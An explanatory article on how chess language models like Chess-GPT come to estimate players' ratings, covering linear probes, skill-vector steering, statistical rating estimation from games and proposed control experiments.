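# How chess language models estimate player ratings, and how a skill vector changes their play

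## Why predicting the next chess move rewards an estimate of the player's rating

A chess language model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in written records of chess games, most often games between people. Nobody instructs the model to play well, but it can play against an opponent by writing the next move each time the opponent's reply is added to the text.

Beginners and masters play differently, so a network that predicts human moves can predict them better if it estimates how strong the players are. Chess is an unusually convenient place to look for such an estimate because the large public collections of games list each player's rating. Researchers can compare these ratings with the network's internal activations, and they can also change the activations and count how many games the network then wins.

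### Ratings

The number is a rating, and the best-known kind is the Elo rating. Its meaning lies in differences. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the formula for the first player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. With D = 200 the power of ten is about 0.316 and E comes to 0.76, so the stronger player should collect roughly three points in every four games. Only the gap matters: 1200 against 1000 gives the same expectation as 2600 against 2400. One can also run the formula backwards and turn a score into a rating gap, which is how people put a chess program on the scale.

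Most of the games in this field come from Lichess, a free chess server whose ratings are not strictly Elo ratings. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* explains that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) still uses Elo, while Lichess uses Glicko-2, a later system that predicts results more accurately and starts every newcomer at 1500. The median Lichess player is rated close to 1500. Lichess ratings are often higher than the same person's FIDE or Chess.com ratings, but Lichess says they can't be compared directly because each rating only places a player within one pool of opponents. The description of the dataset *lichess_games* notes that the WhiteElo and BlackElo tags in Lichess files hold Glicko-2 ratings. In research on chess models, "Elo" usually means one of these Lichess ratings, which is a problem only when someone compares it with a rating from another source.

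### From moves to characters

Lichess publishes its rated games in monthly files in PGN, the standard text notation for chess. A PGN record contains the game's moves, which may follow header lines that give the players' names, their ratings and the result. In "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" White advances a pawn to the square e4, Black answers with a pawn to e5, and White brings a knight (N) to f3. The text never lists where the pieces stand, so a reader has to replay the game from the start to know whether a bishop can still reach some square on move 40.

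A model that works character by character receives the text so far and gives a probability to each character that could come next. After "1.e4 e5 2." it should give N a fairly high probability and #, the sign for checkmate, almost none. After N, it predicts the next character in the same way, and the probability of a whole move is the product of the probabilities of its characters. At each step of training, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the character that actually came next, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce this penalty. On average, the penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. If people in some position play a blunder 40% of the time, the best prediction gives the blunder a probability of 40%, however bad the move is.

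### Chess-GPT

The main models in this research are small. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, on 16 million Lichess games. Both are called Chess-GPT. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, the other has 16 layers and 50 million, and both started from random weights. The games contain about 6.5 billion characters, and each model trained on roughly 60 billion, or about nine passes through the collection. Training the larger model took 38 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

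Neither model received the rules of chess, a picture of the board, or the players' ratings. A model that could read a rating in its input would have no need to infer one. The vocabulary has 32 characters, and the notation for moves uses all of them: ten digits, eight letters for the columns of the board, five letters for pieces, and nine signs (x for a capture, + and # for check and mate, = for a promotion, the O and the hyphen of castling, the full stop, the space, and a semicolon that marks the start of a game). That leaves no square brackets or quotation marks for a header listing the ratings. The code in Karvonen's repository *chess_llm_interpretability* also keeps the ratings out of the input. It gives the model each game as a string of the form ";1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and stores White's rating in a separate column, which is used only to label examples for the later analysis.

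The 8-layer model makes a legal move 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer model 99.8%. Memory of old games can't account for this. Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 of the model's games and found that each one differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

Karvonen measured the models' strength by playing them against Stockfish 16, a very strong chess program with adjustable levels, at its weakest setting, level 0. The 8-layer model scored 46% and the 16-layer model 64%. Games that reached 90 turns stopped there, near the limit of the text the models can take in. Stockfish then judged the position, and an advantage of more than one pawn counted as a win. The official estimate for level 0 is 1320 Elo, from tests with two minutes of thinking time per move. Karvonen allowed a tenth of a second, found in test matches that the difference hardly mattered at this level, and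 settled on about 1300. Under the Elo formula, 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 points and 46% to a deficit of about 30, which would place the 16-layer model near 1400 and the 8-layer model near 1270.

These figures are rough because they rest on a single opponent, and in an earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen put the larger model's rating at 1500 after a longer training run. His later experiments limited Stockfish by the number of positions it could examine rather than by time. In this second set of baselines, the same two models score 49.6% and 69.6% when unmodified. The average rating in the training games is 1690, but that is a Lichess rating, which isn't on the same scale as the Stockfish estimate.

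### A mixture of players

Suppose that players come in a few skill levels s. The probability of the next move, given the game so far, then splits up as follows:

$$P(\text{move} \mid \text{game}) = \sum_s P(\text{move} \mid \text{game}, s)\; P(s \mid \text{game})$$

This follows from ordinary probability, without any assumption about neural networks. The first factor in the sum describes how players of level s move in this position. The second is the probability that this player belongs to level s, given the moves so far. Training rewards a model for predicting the left-hand side accurately. To do that across many games, the model must adjust its predictions to new evidence about skill in the same way the second factor would.

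An invented example shows how quickly a player's moves can indicate their strength and improve the forecast of their next move. Suppose every player is either strong or weak, and the two types are equally common. In a certain position, strong players choose a certain move 30% of the time and weak players choose it 15% of the time. Before any evidence about the player, the best forecast for the move is the average, 22.5%. If the player makes the move, the probability that they are strong rises from 1/2 to (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 2/3. Two more moves with the same probabilities, independent of the first and of each other once the player's type is fixed, raise it to 8/9. In a fourth such position, the best forecast for the move strong players favor is 28.3%, up from 22.5%.

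The arithmetic is simpler in odds. Each of these moves is twice as likely from a strong player, so each doubles the odds: from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1, then 8:1. Taking logarithms turns the doubling into addition. With m_i for the player's i-th move,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{strong} \mid \text{game})}{P(\text{weak} \mid \text{game})} = \log \frac{P(\text{strong})}{P(\text{weak})} + \sum_i \log \frac{P(m_i \mid \text{earlier moves}, \text{strong})}{P(m_i \mid \text{earlier moves}, \text{weak})}$$

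Each move adds one term to the sum. A move that favours the strong type two to one adds 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and three of them add 2.08, the logarithm of the earlier 8:1 ratio. Not playing the move is weaker evidence for the weak type. Strong players pass it up 70% of the time and weak players 85%, so the term is −0.19, and it takes between three and four omissions to cancel one time the move is played. The sum is exact even when moves depend on one another, provided each term takes the earlier moves into account, as it does here. The example assumes independence only to simplify the arithmetic.

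Knowing the player's skill makes the next move only slightly easier to predict. In the example, uncertainty about whether the player will make the move is about 0.77 bits for someone who knows nothing about the player, and still about 0.75 bits on average for someone who knows the player's type with certainty. Perfect knowledge of skill therefore removes only 0.024 bits, around 3%, and a real model gains less because it has to infer the type from the moves. However, this small gain is available at move after move in 16 million games. An estimate of skill thus improves prediction, but only an experiment can determine whether a network with 25 million parameters will use some of its capacity for one when it must also learn to keep track of 64 squares.

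Each player's rating helps predict that player's moves. The two ratings are strongly correlated because servers pair players of similar rating, so a blunder by Black is also slight evidence that White is weak.

A model that predicts moves well should therefore play badly when the earlier moves look like those of weak players. Karvonen makes this point in a second blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, about games that open with 20 random moves. People who play like that are probably not skilled, so a model predicting how their game continues should choose legal but weak moves. The model's win rate does fall steeply in such games. On this reading, the fall need not mean that the model has lost track of the position, since its task is to predict moves rather than to win.

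### Looking inside the network

To find out whether a trained model holds an estimate of skill, researchers have to examine what it computes before it makes a prediction. A transformer processes text in layers. At each character it maintains a list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 512 numbers in Chess-GPT. Each layer computes an update from this list and the lists at earlier characters, then adds the update to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next character. Anything the model has worked out about the game and uses for that prediction must pass through these numbers.

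A linear probe is a simple tool for reading a model's activations. A researcher runs the model on games with known ratings, collects the 512 activations at chosen points, and fits two sets of weights, one for a "low-rated" score and one for a "high-rated" score. Each score is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, and the softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities, such as 0.2 and 0.8. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. The probe is kept simple because a more powerful classifier might work out the answer itself from other information in the activations, whereas a weighted sum can do little more than pick up what the model already represents in a simple form.

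The second tool writes instead of reading. A set of 512 weights is also a direction in the space of possible residual streams, and one can push the model along it:

$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

Here x is the residual stream, p is the direction, called a skill vector, and the number α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the opposite way. One way to get p is to subtract a probe's low-rated weights from its high-rated weights. Another, called contrastive activations, is to take the mean residual stream over many games by strong players and subtract the mean over many games by weak ones. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes illegal moves and then random characters.

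Karvonen tested both tools on the position of the pieces before using them to study skill, because results are easier to judge when the right answer is known. Probes on the 16-layer model identified the contents of 99.6% of squares correctly, against about 75% for probes on a network with random weights. He then took a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the residual stream, without changing the text of the game. If the model relies on this representation, it should move as though the piece were gone. The subtraction raised the share of its moves that were legal on a board without the piece from about 41% to 92%. The edit was rather crude, because it also blurred the model's representation of other pieces. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei describes the mechanism that builds the board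 representation as unknown, then proposes an algorithm for it.

The mixture argument makes it plausible that skill, too, lies along a single direction. The log-odds of "strong" against "weak" are a running total with one term per move, and each layer of the model adds to the residual stream. A two-way probe has a matching form, since the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers. If a model kept the running total along one direction, a probe could read it, and adding a multiple of that direction would change the total just as evidence from extra moves would. Adding 2.08 to the total would have the same effect as three of the telling moves in the example.

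None of this proves that a model works that way. Training rewards correct predictions, however the network stores the information behind them. A transformer combines information from earlier characters through weighted averages, so a plain total over moves is not quite the most natural thing for it to compute. Real players also have many different skill levels, and a single number can't distinguish confidence that a player is mid-level from uncertainty between a beginner and a master. The estimate might be spread over several features, or exist only in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. A network could even approximate the left-hand side of the mixture formula by learning many special cases, such as a particular opening followed by a particular kind of blunder, without containing anything that could be called a skill estimate.

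### Three claims that can come apart

The statement that a chess model estimates its players' ratings and that a vector can change the model's playing strength contains three claims.

If the model estimates players' ratings, a probe should be able to recover them from its activations, and clearly better than a probe on an untrained network can. Karvonen reports 90.5% accuracy in telling players below 1550 from players above 2050. Success shows that the activations contain information about skill, but it leaves open what the probe has found. Karvonen allowed in his first post that it might be a feature that mostly correlates with skill.

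Testing whether the model uses its rating estimate to predict a move requires changing the activations and seeing whether the moves change. A probe can't show this, however accurate it is, because a network may contain information that doesn't affect its output.

The last claim, that changing the estimate changes play in the way a change of skill would, is hard to establish. A drop in win rate after subtracting the vector is weak evidence, since almost any large enough disruption to a network makes it play worse. A rise is stronger evidence, because damaging a network doesn't usually improve its play. After random openings, adding the vector multiplied the larger model's win rate by 2.6. But win rate measures only results. Players rated 2000 have characteristic preferences and mistakes, and a model whose estimate had really moved to 2000 should reproduce both. A direct test would compare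 the altered model's choices, position by position, with the moves that people at that rating actually made.

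## How much a single game reveals about a player's rating

A network can't learn more about a player than the moves reveal. Researchers have estimated ratings from game records for years without language models, and their results show roughly how much information one game contains about a player's rating.

### The quality of the moves

The most obvious evidence of a player's rating is how good their moves are. A chess engine can score every legal move in a position. Centipawn loss is the difference between the best move's score and the score of the move played, measured in hundredths of a pawn. Letting the opponent take a knight for nothing is a centipawn loss of about 300.

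Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used such scores to rate players by their moves rather than their results. They collected tournament games in which both players were rated within 10 to 20 points of the same round number, from 1600 up to 2700, and ran the engine Rybka 3 on up to 50 moves in each position. They skipped the first eight turns of every game and positions where one side led by more than three pawns. Players rated 2700 chose the engine's top move 56.3% of the time, compared with 46.1% for players rated 2000 and still 42.9% for those rated 1600.

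The size of the mistakes separates players better. Regan and Haworth noticed that people are less careful about small differences when one side is already well ahead, so they shrink the loss accordingly:

$$\delta_i = \int_{v_i}^{v_0} \frac{dz}{1+|z|}$$

Here v₀ is the engine's score for the best move, in pawns, and v_i is its score for the i-th best. Giving up half a pawn counts as 0.41 in an equal position, but only 0.18 when the player is two pawns ahead. The average loss per move on this scale was 0.056 at a rating of 2700 and 0.137 at 1600.

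They then modelled a player's choice among the available moves with two numbers, a sensitivity s and a consistency c:

$$p_i = p_0^{\,1/y_i}, \qquad y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}$$

The probabilities p_i must add up to 1, which fixes p₀, the probability of the best move. A smaller s means the player notices smaller differences. The fitted values are s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 for players rated 2700, and s = 0.168 and c = 0.436 for players rated 1600.

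Suppose an equal position has only two possible moves, one of them half a pawn worse. With these values, the 2700 player finds the better move 83% of the time and the 1600 player 74% of the time. In the running total of log-odds from the previous section, the better move adds about 0.13 in favor of the stronger player and the worse move subtracts about 0.47. The mistake is therefore stronger evidence than the good move, but both are weak evidence, even though the two players are 1,100 points apart.

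Estimating a rating precisely takes many moves. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, converts the fitted numbers into ratings with 95% confidence intervals. Paul Morphy's 129 analyzed moves from an 1859 match give a rating of 2304, with an interval from 1782 to 2827. For 51,962 moves from elite modern tournaments, the interval is only 2721 to 2762. The uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of moves. Regan counts about 30 important decisions in an average game, so Morphy's interval scaled to a single game would extend more than 1,000 points in each direction.

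Rating estimates are noisy even when they draw on a whole tournament. Regan calculated intrinsic ratings for 31 strong players at the 2011 Canadian Open from about 280 moves each. Their Canadian ratings before the event ranged from 2400 to 2739, while their intrinsic ratings ranged from 1939 to 2963. Most of the extra spread is probably due to chance. Intrinsic ratings of this kind use only the moves, but an estimator can also take into account how common each rating is among the players.

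### Openings and clocks

Moves also carry information about a player's rating that has little to do with how good the moves are. Many opening moves are about equally good, but beginners and experts choose them at different rates.

Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, tested how much such habits reveal about a player's rating. They divided Lichess games into seven groups by the average rating of the two players, from below 1000 to above 2250, and trained a separate 5-gram model on each group. A 5-gram model predicts the next move from the previous four, based on how often move sequences occurred in its training games. It has no representation of the board or the rules. To classify a new game, the researchers added up each model's surprisal (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to each move) and picked the group whose model had the lowest total. This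 is the same running total of evidence as before, with seven types of player instead of two.

With 1,000 test games per group, random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The classifier was right 31.7% of the time after 16 half-moves (eight moves by each player). Accuracy was highest for the top group, at 43.3%, and lowest for the 1400 to 1600 group, at 23.3%. Regan and Haworth excluded these first eight turns, so the two methods use almost entirely different evidence.

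The classifier got worse when it used more of the game. After 100 half-moves its accuracy was 26.8%, and in the top group it fell to 15.3%, barely above chance. Extra moves can't remove information, so the fault must lie in the method. Zhong and colleagues suspect that novices play too erratically and experts too inventively for the models to predict. The amount of training data, which ranged from about half a million to three million games per group, may also matter. Once a game leaves familiar openings, a model trained on more games may assign higher probabilities to the moves because its training covered more sequences. That would favor the groups with more training games, regardless of the players' skill.

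Neural move predictors could avoid some of this because, unlike an n-gram model, they take the position into account. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) points out that networks trained to predict moves at different skill levels can also score how likely a move is at each level.

*Predicting chess player rating based on a single game* (2023) combines both kinds of evidence in a set of 30 features. Its models distinguished the lowest-rated players from the highest-rated with 79.3% accuracy, and accuracy fell as the two rating brackets widened towards the middle. Some of the most useful features were based on opening theory and others on a chess engine.

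A model can also use the clock to estimate ratings. In *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, Omori and Tadepalli (2024) trained a network on 1.2 million Lichess games, holding back a fifth for testing. A convolutional network processes each board position, and a recurrent network (an LSTM) combines the results across the game with the time left on the clock. The model estimates both players' ratings after every move, without engine scores or hand-made features.

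The average error was 182 points with clock times and 239 without. Clock times helped most in bullet games, where each player has less than three minutes. There the error fell from 274 to 182, compared with a drop from 185 to 151 in classical games, the slowest kind. Move quality reveals less about a player's rating in fast games, and how players use their time makes up for some of that. But clock times also reveal the type of game, and Lichess keeps separate ratings for different speeds, so part of the gain may come from the network using the average rating for that type as its starting point.

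A single blunder hardly changes the estimate. In one of Omori and Tadepalli's examples, White puts a knight where a bishop can take it, and the estimate of White's rating drops from 1255 to 1241. White's actual rating was 1224.

### From one game to several

In *Guess the Elo*, Soergel, Chnaras and Song measured what happens when an estimator gets more than one game. They used over-the-board tournament games from 2012 to 2024 and scored the moves with Stockfish. They calculated the loss in winning chances instead of raw centipawn loss, for much the same reason that Regan and Haworth shrink their centipawn losses. Falling from seven pawns ahead to five lowers winning chances by about 4%, while falling from two pawns ahead to level lowers them by about 27%.

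From a single game, the best model explained 16% of the variance in ratings. Its estimate was within 300 points of the actual rating 78% of the time, compared with about 72% for always guessing the average. When the features were averaged over ten games by the same player, the best model explained 49% of the variance.

That is a big improvement, but smaller than we would expect if each game were an independent, noisy measurement of the same skill. In that case, going from one game to ten should raise 16% to about 66%. The shortfall suggests that some errors persist from game to game. For example, a player who likes complicated positions will lose more centipawns than an equally strong player who avoids them, and averaging over ten games won't remove that difference.

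Detecting that a player has recently improved or declined is harder. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) extends the Elo system to do this with a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe how people accumulate evidence before making a decision. The system compares the centipawn loss of each move with the loss expected at the player's current rating and adds the result to a running total. When the total reaches an upper or lower boundary, it records a fixed correction. Corrections fade over later games, and the system adds whatever remains to the ordinary Elo rating.

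They tested it on players with at least 100 rated games on Lichess in January 2019, excluding bullet and blitz. When a player's rating was rising or falling, the new system reached each rating level an average of 0.28 games earlier than Elo. Its correction was in the right direction 53.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Larger corrections were more reliable, and weighted by size, 74% of the adjustment was in the right direction. The correction had almost no correlation (0.002) with the rating change in the next game.

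These small gains are consistent with the better results above. Telling a 1200 player from a 2200 player is much easier than telling whether a 1600 player has improved to 1650, and Elo already captures most of the information about skill in 100 games.

### Why average errors can't be compared across datasets

Suppose that one method has an average error of 180 points and another has an average error of 160. The second may still be useless. If ratings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, someone who ignores the game and always guesses the mean has an average error of

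$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

If ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 points, guessing the average rating for every player gives a mean absolute error of 160 points, which is lower than the 182 points of Omori and Tadepalli's network. With a standard deviation of 400 points, the error of the same guess doubles to 319 points.

In Omori and Tadepalli's test data, always guessing the mean rating gives an average error of 346 points and a root-mean-square error of 428. The second figure is the standard deviation if the guess is the mean of the test data. The ratio of the two errors is 0.81, close to the value for a normal distribution. (The paper gives a standard deviation of 366, which doesn't fit its own results for this guess.) The range of ratings also explains some of the differences between kinds of game. The network's error is lowest in classical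 games, at 151 points, but guessing the mean there gives an error of only 246. In blitz the network's error is 183 and guessing the mean gives 378, so the network removes 52% of the error in blitz and only 39% in classical.

R², the share of the variance explained, gives a fairer comparison. It is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of guessing the mean. The table gives root-mean-square errors for Omori and Tadepalli's networks (Lichess) and the best models of Soergel and colleagues (tournaments). Some figures are calculated from others.

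| Data and input | Error of the model | Error of guessing the mean | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess, one game, moves and clock | 238 | 428 | 69% |
| Lichess, one game, moves only | 303 | 428 | 50% |
| Tournaments, one game, moves only | 257 | 281 | 16% |
| Tournaments, ten games, moves only | 216 | about 300 | 49% |

The tournament model, given one game, has a lower error than the Lichess network that sees only moves (257 points against 303), but so does guessing the mean rating in the tournament data. Measured by R², the Lichess network does better, explaining half of the variance in ratings while the tournament model explains a sixth. R² accounts for how well guessing the mean would do, but it also rises when the ratings are more spread out, because the same evidence separates beginners from masters more easily than it separates masters from each other. Other error figures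 need the same comparison with guessing the mean, including the error of about 150 points that Karvonen reports for a probe on Chess-GPT.

### What a good estimate looks like

A good estimate from one game should lie closer to the average rating than the player's moves alone would suggest. A brilliant game could come from a grandmaster or from an ordinary player on a good day, and there are far more ordinary players. If the moves explain half of the variance in ratings, the best linear estimate for players rated 400 points above the mean will, on average, be 200 points above it.

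In the Lichess blog post *Guess the rating*, three different models all showed this pull towards the middle, guessing too high for weak players and too low for strong ones. The author attributes this partly to the shortage of games at the extremes. More data would help, but some of the pull would remain as long as the games are ambiguous, because guessing closer to the middle then minimizes the squared error.

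Rating estimates from a single game can be far off for exceptional players. Omori and Tadepalli describe a 25-move bullet game between players rated 2922 and 3163, for whom their network estimated 1459 and 1460, almost exactly what one would guess without looking at the game.

The estimate should also come with a range. For a typical Lichess player, an estimator as good as the moves-only network could justifiably report 1700 as "probably between 1400 and 2000", and clock data would narrow that range by about 65 points on each side. At move five the range should be nearly as wide as the spread of ratings in the whole population, then shrink as the game goes on.

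## Reading a player's rating from the model's activations

Chess-GPT receives only moves, so a probe on its activations can't recover more evidence of a player's skill than a single game contains. The probe can show how much of that evidence the model has encoded in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Karvonen first tried to predict White's rating as a number, then switched to the easier task of separating weak players from strong ones.

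### The probe

For layer l of the model, the two-class probe is

$$P_l = \text{softmax}(A_l W_l)$$

where A_l is the residual stream after that layer, and W_l is a table of weights with 512 rows and 2 columns, one for "low-rated" and one for "high-rated". Every layer gets its own probe. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games from outside the model's training data and tested them on another 10,000.

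The labels are White's ratings, and the probe's inputs are the activations at the full stop before a White move. For example, the string ";1.e4 e5 2." ends in a full stop just before the model predicts White's second move. Karvonen's probes use only the full stops between turns 25 and 35 because he expected skill to be hard to judge earlier in the game.

The code in *chess_llm_interpretability* keeps only games of at least 365 characters and cuts them to that length, which is about 33 turns. This removes half of all games, including any that ended in a quick checkmate, so the probe's data doesn't include the most lopsided games.

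### Predicting the rating as a number

The first probe was a regression that predicted the rating as a weighted sum of the 512 numbers. Its average error was 150 points. For comparison, Karvonen trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and that probe's average error was 215 points.

He found this hard to interpret because White was rated between 1550 and 1900 in most of the games. Telling a 1700 player from a 1900 player is difficult for any method, and when ratings are this close together, even a useless estimator has a fairly small error.

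If ratings are normally distributed, the probe on the random network did no better than always guessing the mean rating. Karvonen's first write-up gives 1516 and 2029 as the cut-offs for the weakest and strongest groups of players, and the code makes each of these groups a sixth of the total. Those cut-offs imply a standard deviation of about 265 points, so always guessing the mean would give an average error of about 212 points.

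On the same assumptions, the probe on Chess-GPT explained about half of the variance in ratings. Omori and Tadepalli trained a network specifically to estimate ratings, and it also explained about half from moves alone. The comparison is loose, because real ratings aren't exactly normally distributed and the two sets of games differ in their players and length. But it suggests the regression was a better result than it looked.

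### Separating weak players from strong ones

Karvonen then left out players rated between 1550 and 2050 and trained a new probe to classify White as below or above that range. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer of each network.

| Network | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Lichess games | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Random weights | 70.2% | 69.3% |

With thousands of test games, chance can't explain a gap of around 20 points. The first write-up used slightly different cut-offs and had similar results, about 89% for the trained networks and 66% for the random ones. Karvonen compares this with work at OpenAI in 2017, where a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews turned out to represent whether a review was positive. A linear probe on that network, trained on only 232 labelled examples, was the best sentiment classifier of its time.

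Leaving out players with middling ratings makes the task much easier. For example, if ratings and the probe's scores follow a joint normal distribution, and the scores explain half of the variance in ratings, the chance that the probe places a player in the upper half equals the player's percentile. That chance is 60% for a player at the 60th percentile and 95% for one at the 95th.

The top sixth of players spans percentiles 83 to 100, so the probe classifies 92% of them correctly on average and, by symmetry, 92% of the bottom sixth. If it had to place every player above or below the median, it would be right only 75% of the time, because it does little better than chance on players near the middle.

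An accuracy of 90.5% on the extremes therefore indicates roughly the same performance as an average error of 150 points. In this calculation, a probe with 90.5% accuracy explains 47% of the variance. The random networks' 70% accuracy corresponds to about 11%, which would make the average error only 6% lower than guessing the mean. This is why the random network looked useless in the regression but clearly beats chance when classifying the extremes.

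### What the untrained network measures

It's surprising that a probe can reach 70% accuracy on a network with random weights, because such a network has learned nothing about chess. The code in *chess_llm_interpretability* sorts White's ratings into six groups of nearly equal size and uses the lowest and the highest. A probe that always gave the same answer would therefore be right about half the time, so unequal classes can't explain the 70%.

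The extra 20 points must come from the text of the game, which passes through the random network in scrambled form. Even with random weights, a transformer's weighted averages over earlier characters depend on how often each character has occurred, so the residual stream carries a rough count of captures (x), checks (+) and castling moves (O). It also encodes the position in the text. The full stop of turn 26 comes later if earlier moves took more characters to write, such as "Nxe5+" rather than "e4". If weak and strong players differ in how often they capture or give check, a probe can use these signals to tell them apart without any information about the board. Nobody seems to have checked which of the signals the probe uses.

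The probe's score on the untrained network therefore shows how much a linear probe can recover without training. Training added the remaining 20 points. However, it also gave Chess-GPT an accurate representation of the board, and presumably many other features that help to predict moves. Any of these could make a rating easier to read, so the comparison with the untrained network can't show that the model learned to estimate skill specifically.

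In the random control networks, the probe's accuracy rises in deeper layers, although no layer has learned anything. Karvonen calls this peculiar and leaves it for further work. Accuracy may rise because each random layer adds new nonlinear combinations of the character counts, such as "many captures and no castling", giving the probe more features to use. Repeating the measurement with many sets of random weights, and with the nonlinear parts of the layers switched off, would test this explanation.

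### Where skill appears in the network

In the trained models, the skill probe is most accurate at the final layer, while the board probe peaks earlier. The board probe is most accurate at layer 6 in the 8-layer model, but doesn't reach comparable accuracy until layer 12 in the 16-layer model.

The test suite in *chess_llm_interpretability* contains reference values for every layer of the 8-layer model. They come from short training runs, and the tests allow deviations of up to 3 points, so small differences between layers mean little.

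| Layer | Weak or strong player | Contents of each square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 66.3% | 74.6% |
| 3 | 64.1% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| 7 | 87.6% | 97.8% |
| 8 | 87.8% | 96.1% |

Activations from the first three layers predict a player's skill no better than those from a random network. What the model learned about skill can be read from layer 4 onwards, with the largest improvement in prediction between layers 4 and 5.

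Karvonen hypothesizes from this difference in timing that the model estimates the player's skill while it works out the board and a range of possible moves. The estimate would then influence which move the model selects in the final layers. His layer measurements can't confirm this hypothesis.

The reference values fit the first half of the idea reasonably well. By layer 5, the skill probe has made three quarters of its total gain, while the board probe has made only half of its gain. We would expect the opposite order if the model first worked out the full board and then used it to estimate the player's skill. But a probe detects information only in linear form, and the model might have represented the board accurately in some other form earlier. It's also possible that the signal at layer 5 comes from things that don't require an accurate board, such as the opening, and that later layers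 add an assessment of the moves.

A more direct test would damage the board representation in the middle layers and measure the skill probe's accuracy in later layers. If the two computations are parallel, the accuracy should hardly change.

It is harder to show with probes that the estimate affects the model's choice of move. We would expect a peak at the final layer if the estimate affects the choice there. But by that point the residual stream largely consists of the model's forecast for the next character, which should also differ between weak and strong players. The probe may partly be detecting this forecast instead of a separate estimate.

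### What else the probe could be picking up

Several features that merely correlate with skill could account for the probe's accuracy:

- **The opening.** Zhong and colleagues' classifier got well above chance from the first eight moves of each player, using a method that has no representation of the board. By turn 25, the pawn structure still contains traces of the opening.
- **Material.** Players of similar strength are about equally likely to be ahead, so the sign of the advantage shouldn't help much. Its size might, because large advantages are more common when both players blunder. The number of pieces left on the board could help too.
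- **The opponent.** Because the two players' ratings are usually close, a feature that tracked the general quality of the game would do well on this test even if it didn't distinguish between the players.
- **The speed of the game.** People make more mistakes in fast games, and Lichess keeps separate ratings for different speeds. The model never sees the clock, but it may pick up signs of haste.

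The probe can't learn that weak players' games end sooner, because the code cuts all games to the same number of characters and takes the activations at the same turns. The only length cue left is the number of characters each move takes to write, which even the random networks can pick up.

Any estimate of skill from a single game has to rely on things that correlate with skill, and the ideal estimator in the mixture formula would use the opening as well, so not all of these are alternatives to a skill estimate. The important question is whether the model itself combines the evidence into one estimate or the probe combines it.

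A linear probe is well suited to combining evidence. Suppose the model represents the opening, whether White castled early, and how many pieces are left, each for a separate purpose. Suppose also that in some game each of these independently doubles the odds that the player is strong. Starting from even odds, the probe can add up the three contributions and arrive at odds of 8:1, even if nothing in the model adds them. It would be just as accurate if the model had computed the total itself.

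This is a serious problem for the claim that the model estimates ratings. The usual argument for linear probes is that they are too simple to compute the answer themselves. That argument is convincing when the probe reads the board, because a piece's position isn't a weighted sum of the characters in the text. It is weaker for skill, because a good estimate of a player's rating is close to a weighted sum of many small pieces of evidence.

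Even if the model computes the total, the probe's accuracy would be the same whether or not the model uses that total to choose moves.

### Controls that would help

Some of these explanations make different predictions, and it wouldn't take new models to test them.

The simplest control would be to apply the existing probe to the players left out of its training data. If the probe detects an estimate of skill, its average score should rise steadily across the four middle rating groups. If it detects something that only beginners do, the score should be nearly flat across most of the range and drop at the lowest ratings.

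Another test would hold the correlates fixed by comparing weak and strong players only in games with the same opening, material on the board and time control. If accuracy stayed close to 90%, those features couldn't be responsible for much of it. Researchers could also train a linear probe on the exact position and the opening moves, without any activations, and see how close it gets to the same accuracy. This baseline would be much stricter than a random network, because it includes the board information that Chess-GPT acquired in training.

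Karvonen has trained a model that would make a good control for testing whether Chess-GPT estimates skill or only tracks the board. Nearly all of its training games were between versions of Stockfish, with White at about 3200 Elo and Black anywhere from 1300 to 3200. A probe reads the board from this model with 99.2% accuracy, but estimating White's skill would have done little to help the model predict moves, because that skill hardly varied. The first write-up doesn't report how accurately a probe can predict skill from this model. If a probe could predict the ratings of human White players from its activations about as well as from Chess-GPT's, then tracking the board would be enough to explain the result. A much lower accuracy would suggest that Chess-GPT estimates skill, but the accuracy could also be lower because human games are unfamiliar to the control model.

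Testing for the opponent's influence requires games between mismatched players. When a 1500 player has White against a 2100 player, a probe for White's skill should classify White as weak, and a probe for Black's skill should classify Black as strong. If both probes gave the same classification, the model would be tracking the overall quality of the game. The code in *chess_llm_interpretability* has an option for probing Black's side, but the published results cover only White.

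Chess-GPT represents pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as White or Black. Karvonen suspects that the model learns one procedure for choosing a move and uses it for both sides. If it treats skill the same way, it should represent the skill of whoever is about to move. A more specific version of this test would train a probe before White's moves and apply it before Black's moves without retraining. The probe's estimates should then follow Black's rating.

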